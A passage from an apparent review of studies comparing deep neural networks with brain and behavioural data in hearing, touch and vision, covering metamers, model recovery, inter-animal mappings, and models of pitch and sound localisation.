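In hearing, better networks still predict brain responses better, at least on the data available so far. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 trained networks with fMRI responses from 28 people who all heard the same 165 two-second natural sounds. Most networks predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than a standard model made of filters for patterns in frequency and time. Middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deep layers best predicted those in the areas around it.

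Nine of the networks came from other groups and differed in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of the task, the team trained the other ten using two architectures and several tasks. Networks trained to recognise words, speakers and background sounds together gave the best predictions overall. Networks trained on speech in noise predicted brain responses better than those trained on speech in quiet, perhaps because animals also have to hear in noise. Some engineering systems that were state of the art for their own tasks predicted brain responses poorly.

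In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 36 models, using the same recordings. They also scored each model on six tasks, including recognising musical notes, spoken commands and environmental sounds. Across models, the average task score correlated at about 0.90 with how well the model predicted the fMRI responses. Leaving out the four weakest models lowered this to about 0.70. With RSA instead of regression, leaving them out lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.44 in one group of listeners and from 0.84 to 0.50 in the other. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between the weakest models and the rest.

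The relation between task performance and brain prediction also depends on the sounds. After the weak models were excluded, performance on the two speech tasks had little or no clear relation to brain prediction. A model trained only on speech predicted brain responses worse than the same model trained only on music, and mixed training was better still. Pepino and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on mixed audio had an advantage because the 165 test sounds were also a mixture. The Dasheng models are a partial exception to the main trend. They were trained on 272,000 hours of audio, compared with about 11,000 for the main version of EnCodecMAE, and did well on the tasks, but predicted brain responses less well than other recent models.

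An fMRI study can assign only one number per voxel to a two-second sound. Ahmed and colleagues tested a much finer time scale by recording spikes from the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys that heard English sentences and monkey calls. They counted spikes in 50-millisecond windows and predicted the counts from six speech networks. For the best layers, the median corrected correlation was about 0.65 for sentences. A network's accuracy at recognising speech was unrelated to how well it predicted the neurons' responses, most likely because monkeys don't need to recognise English words. Untrained networks also predicted the responses surprisingly well if their input was a spectrogram, which lists the energy at each frequency over time. As with the engineering sketches, stacked random nonlinearities can provide much of what a linear readout needs.

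A network can match the brain well overall without matching it at every stage. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) followed speech from the auditory nerve to the cortex and compared HuBERT, a self-supervised network, with a baseline of known acoustic and phonetic features.

| Stage | Source of the responses | HuBERT's gain over the baseline |
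|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulation | 39.9% |
| Inferior colliculus (midbrain) | Simulation | 76.3% |
| Primary auditory cortex | Electrodes in patients | 3.4%, not reliable |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Electrodes in patients | 23.0% |

The two largest gains show only that the network resembles other models of the ear and midbrain. For recorded activity, its advantage is clear in the superior temporal gyrus, where the tenth of its 12 transformer layers predicted responses best. Li and colleagues found no layer that reliably beat the baseline in the primary auditory cortex, so a network can match earlier and later stages of a sensory pathway without explaining a stage between them.

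### Touch

Much less data exists for touch. Chung, Shen and colleagues simulated the 30 whiskers of a mouse and swept 9,981 virtual objects past them (*Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, 2025). They fed the forces and torques at the whiskers into 62 models, many of which learned to sort the objects into 117 categories. They used RSA, which doesn't fit weights to the neurons, to compare the models with 999 units recorded in 11 mice from the barrel cortex, the area that receives whisker signals.

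Models with recurrent connections, which carry activity from one moment to the next, matched the mouse recordings best. Among models trained with labels, those that categorised objects better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.59. Self-supervised models matched the neurons about as well as the supervised models did, although they were only roughly a tenth as accurate at categorisation. Categorisation itself is therefore unlikely to explain why a model matches the mouse's neurons.

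The best models even matched the mice better than the mice matched one another. However, the average score between mice was only 0.18, because the experiment had only six stimuli: a concave and a convex object, each at three distances. Six stimuli make 15 pairs, which is very few for a similarity matrix. The highest corrected score between two mice was 1.16, a sign that the noise correction was unstable. Chung and colleagues also scored each model by its best layer, while each mouse had only one set of recordings. The result makes recurrence a promising hypothesis about touch, but a richer set of stimuli could easily change the ranking.

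### Equal predictions, different codes

These studies all measure how well a network predicts the brain. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) examined what models encode when they predict equally well. Its eight models were digital twins, networks fitted directly to recordings so that experimenters can use them in place of an animal. They were trained on videos and V1 recordings of three mice running freely in an arena. The models differed only in the design of their visual encoder, which turned each frame into 108 numbers. A recurrent layer of 512 units then combined five frames, and a weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinearity predicted each neuron's next response.

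The team then froze the models and fitted linear probes for three features that were not training targets. One probe sorted striped patterns into eight ranges of orientation, one detected a low-contrast target, and one classified a cloud of dots as moving left or right. The table gives each model's correlation with held-out neural responses, followed by the accuracy of the three probes. For contrast and motion, accuracy is averaged over easy and hard stimuli.

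| Visual encoder | Neural prediction | Orientation (chance 0.125) | Contrast (chance 0.5) | Motion (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
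| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

The first two models predict the neurons almost equally well and do equally well on contrast and motion, but their orientation scores differ by 0.162. Similarly, RegNet scores 0.601 on orientation and AlexNet scores 0.405, although their prediction scores differ by only 0.003. Someone studying how V1 encodes orientation, the feature it is best known for, could therefore reach different conclusions from two models that predict the mouse neurons about equally well.

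Three things limit how much we can conclude from the exact size of the gap. SqueezeNet's orientation score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three training runs. The test patterns were also blurrier and noisier than those used to fit the probe, so the score partly measures robustness. Finally, the orientation probe used the encoder's 108 numbers, while the neural predictions came from the later recurrent layer, which might recover orientation from a format that a linear probe can't decode.

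Still, models that predicted brain responses better had higher probe accuracy on average. Across the eight models, the correlation was 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, although the last could be due to chance. Better predictors also spread their activity over more dimensions. Lima and colleagues measured this by fitting k^(−α) to the variance of the kth principal component. With α = 1, roughly the value for mouse V1, the 200th component has a tenth of the variance of the 20th, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. All the models had a larger α than V1, but those that predicted better were closer to V1's value.

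The tuning of single units poorly predicted what the whole layer encoded. Many units were about as selective for orientation as V1 neurons, but a model's average orientation selectivity correlated at only 0.31 with its orientation score.

### When the wrong model fits best

If several models fit about equally well, model recovery can test whether collecting more data would identify the best one. An experimenter generates artificial data from one known model, fits all the candidates to these data, and checks whether the model that generated them fits best.

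Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for human judgments of similarity. The original data came from people who saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a table of weights W that transforms the model's activations X, giving the similarity matrix

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ.

The more similar two of the pictures are, the more likely the model is to choose the third. The researchers fitted each model to about 4.5 million human choices, then adjusted the randomness of its choices to match that of people. They then replaced the human participants with one model at a time and fitted all 20 models from scratch to its choices.

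With 100,000 simulated choices, the comparison picked the true model, the one that had generated the data, less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it picked the true model less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, as the comparison often picked one version of CLIP when other models had generated the data. Giving every model the same number of features didn't help. Models whose geometry changed most during fitting were especially hard to identify, which suggests that the flexible weights had removed some of the differences between models.

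Allowing fewer changes to the activations made the true model easier to identify but also made all the models worse at predicting people's responses. Researchers who choose the method with the most accurate predictions therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on stimuli for which their predictions disagree, since these can distinguish models that ordinary photographs cannot.

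They stress that their percentages don't carry over to neural recordings. A choice among three pictures provides far less information than the responses of hundreds of neurons. But their test was easier than a real experiment in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates. No artificial network is the visual system, so the winner of a real comparison is at best the closest approximation among the networks tested.

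### Another animal as the standard

A noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one particular brain would get. Feather and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because even another animal of the same species would fall short of it. Their NeuroAI Turing test instead compares the model with other animals. Researchers choose a measure and calculate the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour.

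Models of macaque IT and of mouse visual cortex come close to meeting this standard on existing datasets. Models of the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, tested on predicting what will happen in a scene, fall far short. For hearing, RSA still shows a clear gap between networks and human listeners.

The main objection is that poor data make the test easy. If an experiment records few neurons or uses few stimuli, the animals' recorded responses will hardly resemble each other, and a mediocre model will pass. In the touch results, for example, the standard was a score of only 0.18. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a flaw in the dataset, and that researchers can check whether agreement between animals keeps rising as they record more neurons. If it does, the animals are more alike than they appear in the data.

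The statistical part of the definition has the same weakness. With two animals and a symmetric measure, there is one distance between the animals and two between the model and an animal. The distance between the animals would be the smallest of the three a third of the time by chance, so a rank test could never reject a model at the usual 5% level. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless there are many animals. A better criterion would require the model to fall within a margin set in advance.

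Others worry that researchers will optimise for the test and neglect what it was meant to measure. Feather and colleagues answer that researchers can vary the measure, and that scores have not risen steadily over years of benchmarking. A model might also match each animal better than the animals match one another, because it resembles an average brain. It would then pass the test easily without being a realistic model of an individual brain.

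### Mappings that real brains need

The test does not determine which measure to use. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose basing the choice on comparisons between animals. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, and then allow only those mappings between a model and a brain. Because responses can be mapped in either direction between two animals, they also map in both directions between a model and a brain, which addresses the problem of unused features.

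To explore how one animal's responses might map onto another's, one study trained copies of a network from different random seeds and treated them as a population of animals. Weighted sums of one copy's activations predicted another's only moderately well, but the two copies were almost linearly related before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity was softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), a smooth version of replacing negative values with zero. Suppose a unit in one copy has a total input of u and a unit in the other has −u. For u = −3, 0 and 3, the first outputs 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05, and the second outputs 3.05, 0.69 and 0.05. A straight line through the two extremes predicts 2.40 for the middle case instead of 0.69. Undoing the softplus, applying a linear map and then restoring the softplus makes the prediction exact.

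This three-step mapping predicted the same layer in other copies of the network better than ordinary regression did, and it distinguished different layers better. An approximate version gave the best predictions between 31 mice. For human fMRI it had no advantage over ridge regression, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons for the nonlinearity to be detectable.

In the comparison by Thobani and colleagues, matching single units did worst, both at predicting the same area in another individual and at separating areas. Wu and colleagues found that unit matching separated families of networks better than regression did, but they measured separation differently. Suppose unit matching gives scores of 0.2 for the same area and 0.1 for different areas, with a spread of 0.02, while regression gives 0.7 and 0.5, with a spread of 0.1. Wu and colleagues' measure divides the difference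 by the spread, which gives 5 for unit matching and 2 for regression. Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score, which divides the difference by the larger dissimilarity. If dissimilarity is 1 minus the score, unit matching gets 0.11 and regression gets 0.40. The silhouette score penalises a method that finds little similarity between two brains even in the same area, which makes sense if the aim is to predict one individual from another.

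Mapping in both directions made a large practical difference. One comparison included networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex and are trained so that neighbouring units respond alike. Regression from model to brain hardly distinguished these networks from ordinary ones. Regression from brain to model favoured the networks trained with a moderate version of this constraint. Earlier work had found that this version best reproduced the layout of the visual cortex.

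Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse regression, from brain to model, has its own weakness, because experimenters record only a sample of an area's neurons. If the area encodes features a, b and c, but the electrodes reach only neurons that encode a, the recordings can't predict b and c. A model that encodes all three features will then score lower than a model that encodes only a.

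## Which inputs a network treats as the same

Regression, RSA and CKA all compare two systems on a chosen set of stimuli, usually natural photographs. Two systems can agree on every stimulus in the set and still discard different information. If apples' colour always matched their ripeness, a system that responded only to colour would agree with one that responded only to ripeness on every natural apple. But only the colour system would treat a ripe red apple and an unripe apple dyed red as the same. To tell the systems apart, an experimenter needs inputs that only one of them treats as the same.

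Most layers respond identically to many different inputs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many directions of change a layer ignores near a given input. If the input has d numbers, and small changes to it can move the activations in r independent directions, then d − r independent directions of change have no effect. For ResNet-50's averaged layer, d is 150,528 and r is at most 2,048, so the layer ignores at least 148,480 directions of small change. The same minimum applies to any layer of this width with inputs of this size, so whether a layer resembles human vision depends on whether people ignore the same changes, not on how many it ignores.

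### Metamers in colour vision

Light has a separate intensity at every wavelength, but the eye reduces it to the responses of three types of cone. Lights with different spectra look identical if they produce the same three responses, because no later stage of vision can recover the difference. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. For example, suppose that a red lamp excites the long-wavelength cones by 4 and the medium-wavelength cones by 1, that a green lamp excites them by 2 and 5, and that neither affects the short-wavelength cones. Two red lamps and one green lamp together produce responses of 10 and 7. A pure yellow light that also produces 10 and 7 looks the same as this mixture, although the mixture contains no yellow wavelength.

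*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Isaac Newton already knew that physically different lights can look the same colour. These matches led to the theory that colour vision is three-dimensional, more than a century before experiments revealed the three types of cone. Scientists thus worked out part of a sensory code from the information it discards, without recording from the cells.

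### How to make a metamer of a layer

Model metamers match in the activations of a network layer instead of in cone responses. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and store the activations A of one layer.
2. Start from white noise and calculate its activations A′ in the same layer.
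3. Measure the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and work out how a small change to each pixel or sound sample would affect it.
4. Change the input slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, keeping the network's weights fixed. Repeat 24,000 times.
5. Keep the result only if it matches the target far better than random pairs of training examples match each other, and if the network assigns it to the same category.

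Later layers receive all their input from the matched layer, so they match too. Earlier layers need not.

The metamer that gradient descent produces depends on the noise it starts from. Suppose a layer has one unit, which adds two pixels, and the target image is (3, 1), which gives an activation of 4. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (2, 2), and starting from (1, 0), it ends at (2.5, 1.5). Only the sum changes, because the difference between the pixels doesn't affect the layer's output. The difference keeps its starting value of 0 or 1, whereas the target's is 2. A metamer of a linear layer therefore matches the target in whatever the layer preserves, and is otherwise as random as the starting noise.

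The search returns only a small sample of a layer's metamers, and the starting image can affect how that sample looks to people. Broderick and colleagues made pairs of images that matched in local averages of brightness or contrast. People could tell the images in a pair apart more easily when the search had started from natural photographs instead of noise.

### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues reasoned that if a network has the same invariances as human object recognition, people should recognise a dog in the network's metamers of a dog. They did not require a metamer to look identical to the original, because even a good model of recognition would fail that test. An object classifier does not need to preserve the background, which people can use to tell two pictures of a dog apart.

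One study tested ten vision networks using metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. A metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a given network layer as the original photograph. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Metamers of early layers closely resembled the originals and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell from layer to layer, and for the last layers it was close to the 1 in 16 expected from guessing, although the networks classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's mistakes followed no reliable pattern.

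The result was similar for hearing. Two networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording from its cochleagram, a representation that imitates how the inner ear separates sound into frequencies. Participants typed which of 793 words they heard. Their accuracy fell sharply when they listened to metamers of late layers, which sounded like noise.

Four self-supervised vision networks showed the same decline, so training with category labels was not the cause. The tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture more than shape was not the cause either, because training on pictures with altered textures, which reduces that tendency, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

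Adversarial training helped more. It alters each training image slightly, in the way most likely to mislead the network, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. People recognised the metamers of networks trained this way much better, but random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. For hearing, altering the cochleagram worked better than altering the sound wave. But in every network, people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images or sounds. The vision results also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because people chose from only 16 categories and can often pick the right one from a badly distorted picture.

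Resistance to misleading alterations alone does not explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the more resistant ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on V1. People recognised the smoothing network's metamers much better, mainly those from its middle layers.

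### What the failures imply

If people can't recognise a network's metamers, the network ignores differences that matter to human recognition. But the brain may still encode the same features as the layer being tested. Hearing, for example, uses averages of a sound over time, although these averages alone are not enough to identify a word. People can also recognise the metamers of a network that doesn't resemble human vision. They would recognise those of a network that only copied its input, because it discards nothing.

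How well a network predicted brain responses was mostly a poor guide to these failures. Across 26 vision networks, prediction scores had no reliable relation to how well people recognised the metamers, for any of four visual areas. For the auditory cortex as a whole, the correlation was −0.06. We would expect this if the networks differ mainly in how they respond to inputs that the brain experiments did not include.

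Most of the mismatch seems to come from quirks of individual networks. Feather and colleagues tested each network on the other networks' metamers. The networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks, which they would have recognised if all the networks differed from people in the same way. The metamers that other networks did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. By contrast, Qian and colleagues found that networks resembled one another on natural photographs about as much as two monkeys did.

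Each person may also have private invariances, in which case even a perfect model of one person would produce metamers that nobody else could recognise. Feather and colleagues can't test this directly, because making a person's metamers would require access to that person's neural responses. They argue that changes in training and architecture removed many of the networks' private invariances, so a recognition system can work without them. This makes private human invariances less likely but doesn't rule them out.

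They also suggest that brains may achieve invariant recognition without discarding much information. If identity and pose lie along separate directions, a later stage can read out one and ignore the other. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that position, size and pose are easy to decode from the inferior temporal cortex.

### Inputs outside the natural range

A network never trains on images like these noisy metamers, so its training doesn't determine how it should respond to them. One could object that the test penalises networks for their behaviour on inputs that no animal will ever see.

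This objection is fair if the network is only meant to predict responses to natural photographs. It is weaker if the network is meant to explain how people recognise objects, because it would then predict that people see a dog in the noise, and they don't. Starting from noise also doesn't make failure inevitable, since the same procedure produced much more recognisable metamers from adversarially trained networks. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty that favours smooth images, an ordinary network's metamers became easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained one. A stronger constraint towards natural images might help more, but it would also hide the invariances the test is meant to find.

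Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, accept that trade-off because they want to study people rather than networks. Their participants looked at a photograph for between 1 and 10 fixations (pauses of the eye). An image generator then used DINOv2's description of the fixated patches and of a blurred version of the whole scene to produce a new, realistic picture. Five seconds later, participants saw either this picture or the original for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same scene. They accepted many generated scenes as the original. When the generator used the viewer's own fixations, similarity in high-level features such as meaning best predicted whether the viewer accepted the picture. Human metamers can therefore look natural. But the generator produces realistic scenes by design, so the experiment doesn't show that people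 and DINOv2 are insensitive to the same differences.

### A search that holds one unit fixed

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces another way to search for invariant images, called Stretch-and-Squeeze. The method keeps the activation of a single unit, such as a classifier's output for "cup", close to its value for a reference image while pushing the activations of an earlier layer, or the pixels themselves, as far from the reference as possible. A generator trained on naturalistic images turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best lists and varies them over up to 500 rounds. In ResNet-50, pushing the pixels away from the reference mostly changed brightness and contrast, while pushing a late layer's activations away changed the object's pose or added more copies of it.

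In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, depth had the opposite effect to the one it has with metamers. For an ordinary ResNet-50, images made by stretching a late layer were the easiest to recognise. For an adversarially trained one they were the hardest, though people still recognised the adversarially trained network's images better overall. Tausani and colleagues also made metamers from the same photographs and tested both kinds of image on other networks. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary observer networks, for which chance is 0.08.

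| Network and layer used | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pixels | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary, middle layer | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary, late layer | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Adversarially trained, middle layer | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Adversarially trained, late layer | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The third row is consistent with Feather and colleagues' noisy metamers, because the two methods impose different conditions. A late-layer metamer has to match the whole layer, whereas a Stretch-and-Squeeze image has to match only one output and differ as much as possible in that layer. Any image that matches the whole late layer also gives the same output, so the noisy metamers meet the output condition too. The generator is very unlikely to produce them because it is strongly biased towards natural-looking pictures. Finding recognisable images that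 the ordinary network treats as cups therefore doesn't show that its late invariances are fairly human, or that Feather and colleagues' search simply found bad examples.

Another problem with the comparison is that the metamers made for this study seem to have been poor matches in the ordinary network's late layer. They were on average 357 units from their targets, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart. The score of 0.31 may therefore not be that of true metamers. In the adversarially trained network, the metamers were on average 8 units from their targets, and photographs of the same category were 239 apart. Feather and colleagues' own metamers generally had correlations close to 1 with their targets. The images from Stretch-and-Squeeze are approximate too, and in one test on the adversarially trained network they lowered the chosen unit's activation by 34% on average.

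The method's main advantage is that it needs only a unit's responses, not the network's weights, so it could in principle find images that a real neuron treats as the same. An experimenter with electrodes would have to work with a limited sample of neurons, and Tausani and colleagues got similar results when they measured the stretching with only 100 units of a layer. They have not yet tried the method on an animal.

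### Starting from people

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, measure human invariances more directly. They change a photograph along directions derived from texture-like summaries of three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants try to tell the altered picture from the original, and the program uses their answers to adjust the size of the next change until it finds the size they begin to notice.

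People were less sensitive to changes derived from the early layer than to those derived from the late one, and Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision worse in its early processing. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that early-layer metamers were the easiest to recognise, because the experiments test opposite kinds of mismatch. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that a network ignores and people notice, while Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that the network registers and people miss. An early layer that preserves nearly every detail of the image will do well on the first test and badly on the second. To compare changes between layers, Kamao and colleagues scaled them by how much each feature varies across photographs, and another scale could give a different ranking.

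### Matching several networks at once

If the noise in late-layer metamers reflects the quirks of one network, an image that matches several networks at once should contain less of it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting each image for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps to match the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. They judged the final images by how often about 25 other networks classified them correctly.

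Convolutional networks gave the clearest improvement. Metamers from their late layers remained recognisable, whereas late-layer metamers in most of the team's earlier experiments had scored below 0.2. Groups of ordinary transformers produced unnatural-looking images that were hard to recognise. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

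The results for convolutional networks support the idea that they share some invariances and differ in others. But each added network also constrains the image further, which tends to bring it closer to the original regardless of which invariances the networks share. Matching several layers of one network would have been a useful control. Lukas and colleagues describe the images as more human-like, but tested them only on networks and with automatic measures of image quality.

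### Metamers of models fitted to the brain

The same approach can compare encoding models that predict responses in the same brain. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image classifiers from 15 families, such as VGG and ResNet, to predict fMRI responses in V1 and V4. They fitted each classifier separately to each area in each of eight people, which produced 1,280 models. They then made 9,000 metamers, images for which every model in one family predicts voxel responses close to those it predicts for a target photograph.

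Each metamer was tested on other model families by comparing their predicted responses to the metamer and to the photograph it was meant to match. The error is the squared difference between the two predictions, scaled so that 1 is the average for two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.413 in other families. Models fitted to the same recordings can therefore differ considerably in which images they predict will produce the same response. The same metamers produced a similar pattern of errors in models fitted to recordings from other people, with an average correlation of 0.872.

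The disagreement is also asymmetric, which symmetric scores such as CKA can't measure. In one person's V4, metamers from VGG models worked relatively well for other families, but other families' metamers worked less well for VGG. The reverse was true for MobileNet. Family size may partly explain this, because families ranged from 1 to 15 classifiers and a metamer that has to work for more models is more tightly constrained.

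These metamers also started from noise and don't look natural, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies here too. But brain scans could show which predictions are right. If a family of models ignores the same differences as V1, a person's V1 should respond similarly to a photograph and to that family's metamer of it. Ono and colleagues have not yet run this experiment.

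## Changing the sensor or the task to explain a neural code

Prediction scores and metamers show how closely a trained network matches an animal, but not why the animal's code takes the form it does. Ideally, researchers would find out by raising listeners with different ears or among different sounds, but this is mostly impossible in animals and would be unethical in people. They can, however, retrain a network with a different ear, different sounds or a different task while keeping everything else the same.

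Scientists have long used ideal observers for a similar purpose. An ideal observer is the statistically best solution to a task, given the information available at some stage, such as the auditory nerve. If people share its strengths and weaknesses, these probably follow from the task and the available information. But deriving an ideal observer requires writing down the probabilities of all the relevant stimuli, which is feasible for pure tones but not for speech in a noisy street. A trained network isn't provably optimal, but it can learn from recordings of such speech.

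The argument then runs as follows:

1. Networks optimized for a task under some constraint develop a certain code or pattern of behaviour. Networks trained without the constraint, or for another task, do not.
2. Animals have the same code or behaviour, and they face the same task and constraint.
3. Therefore animals have it because it is what optimization for this task under this constraint yields.

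Retraining can establish the first step. The conclusion also requires that evolution and development optimized the animal for something like the task, that training is a fair substitute for those processes, and that no other constraint would produce the same code.

### Pitch with an altered ear

A sung note at 200 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) is made up of harmonics, which are components at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. The lowest, called the fundamental, sets the pitch. The auditory nerve carries information about the harmonics in two ways. Each place along the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear, responds best to one frequency, so strong harmonics produce peaks of activity at different places. Nerve fibres also tend to fire at the same point in each cycle of the sound wave, which is called phase locking. Scientists have argued for decades about how much people use this timing.

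Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to identify the fundamental frequency of 50-millisecond clips of speech and music in background noise. The networks received the simulated firing of 100 auditory nerve fibres and chose among 700 frequencies between 80 and 1,000 Hz. The team tried 400 network designs and kept the ten best. Without training on laboratory tones, these ten reproduced the main results of five classic experiments on human pitch perception. Across all 400 designs, those that did better on natural sounds also matched human results more closely in four of the five experiments.

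The team then retrained the ten network designs with simulated ears that differed in the highest frequency at which phase locking works well. A filter in the simulated hair cells sets this limit, and they tried 50, 320, 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 Hz. The usual estimate for the human ear is about 3,000 Hz. Their main measure was the smallest difference in fundamental frequency that a network could detect, for tones with different lowest harmonics. People detect much smaller differences when a tone contains low-numbered harmonics than when it has only high-numbered ones.

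With the 3,000 Hz limit, the networks did the same. They could detect differences of about 0.3% when all the low harmonics were present, and performance deteriorated from around the sixth harmonic. With lower limits, the best thresholds were worse, and at 1,000 and 50 Hz the deterioration also began at a lower harmonic. Unlike people, networks with low limits also had more trouble with louder tones. Raising the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz changed little. Using ten times as many fibres improved the poor results at 50 Hz only modestly, so a shortage of fibres did not cause them.

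Textbook accounts explain people's reliance on low harmonics by the width of the cochlea's frequency filters, which blur high harmonics together. Saddler and colleagues made the filters twice as narrow, then twice as wide, and also tried an ear that separates all harmonics equally well. Performance still got worse around the sixth harmonic each time.

Changing the training sounds had a much larger effect. Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. Networks trained on synthetic tones with most of their energy at high frequencies did well with high harmonics and poorly with low ones, so their results correlated at −0.98 with those of people. People hear the pitch of a note even when its fundamental is missing, but networks trained without background noise did much worse once the two lowest harmonics were gone. The human pattern thus seems to depend on both natural sounds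 and precise timing.

The networks' internal codes also resembled those of animals. Units in the first layer responded whenever any harmonic matched their preferred frequency. Units in the last layer responded to one fundamental, whichever harmonics carried it, as some neurons in the auditory cortex of marmosets do. The resemblance in the last layer is weak evidence, because training directly rewards that layer for identifying the fundamental. The gradual change across the middle layers is more informative.

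### How much timing each task needs

Even if precise timing helps with pitch, it may not help equally with other hearing tasks. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) built a more realistic simulation, with spikes from 32,000 fibres per ear. Some networks learned to locate sounds in virtual rooms. Others learned to identify both which of 433 people was speaking in a two-second recording and which of 794 words came in the middle. The researchers set the phase-locking limit at 50, 320, 1,000 or 3,000 Hz.

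The study measures both performance on natural sounds in noise and the correlation between the networks' results and people's across a set of laboratory experiments.

| Task | Loss when the limit drops from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits that best match people |
|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error grows by 6.4 degrees | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy falls by 10.5 percentage points | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz about equally |
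| Recognising words | Accuracy falls by 2.1 percentage points | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz about equally |

Task performance and similarity to people largely improved together. Localization stopped improving above 1,000 Hz, which is also the limit that best matched people. Voice recognition gained 8.1 points between 50 and 320 Hz but only 2.0 between 320 and 1,000 Hz, and its match with people improved only over the lower range. This suggests that people show this pattern because hearing uses precise timing to the extent that it helps with everyday tasks.

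Some of the best evidence comes from tasks people do badly. People recognise a familiar voice less well when its pitch is shifted or its harmonics are jittered so that they no longer share a fundamental. Networks with phase locking had the same weakness, while networks with the 50 Hz limit were far less affected. This may be because pitch helps to identify voices in noise, so networks that can extract it from timing come to rely on it. Ranking the networks by accuracy on the altered voices would have favoured the ones that behaved less like people. Neither people nor networks had trouble recognising words in the same altered speech.

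Locating a sound depends partly on the delay between its arrival at the two ears. Networks with the 3,000 Hz limit could detect changes of about 20 millionths of a second in this delay for tones as high as 2,500 Hz, whereas people lose the ability by about 1,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from the two ears cross several synapses before they meet, and each crossing blurs their timing. Saddler and McDermott therefore made the networks process each ear's signal separately and reduce its time resolution before combining the two. The networks no longer outperformed people on high tones, but they located natural sounds as well as before.

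Evolution would then have had little reason to bring the two signals together sooner. High frequencies may be of little use because the delays become ambiguous. A 3,000 Hz tone repeats every 0.33 milliseconds, so a delay of 0.10 milliseconds looks the same as one of 0.43. But the results fit equally well with the simpler possibility that phase locking in the human auditory nerve fades well below 3,000 Hz.

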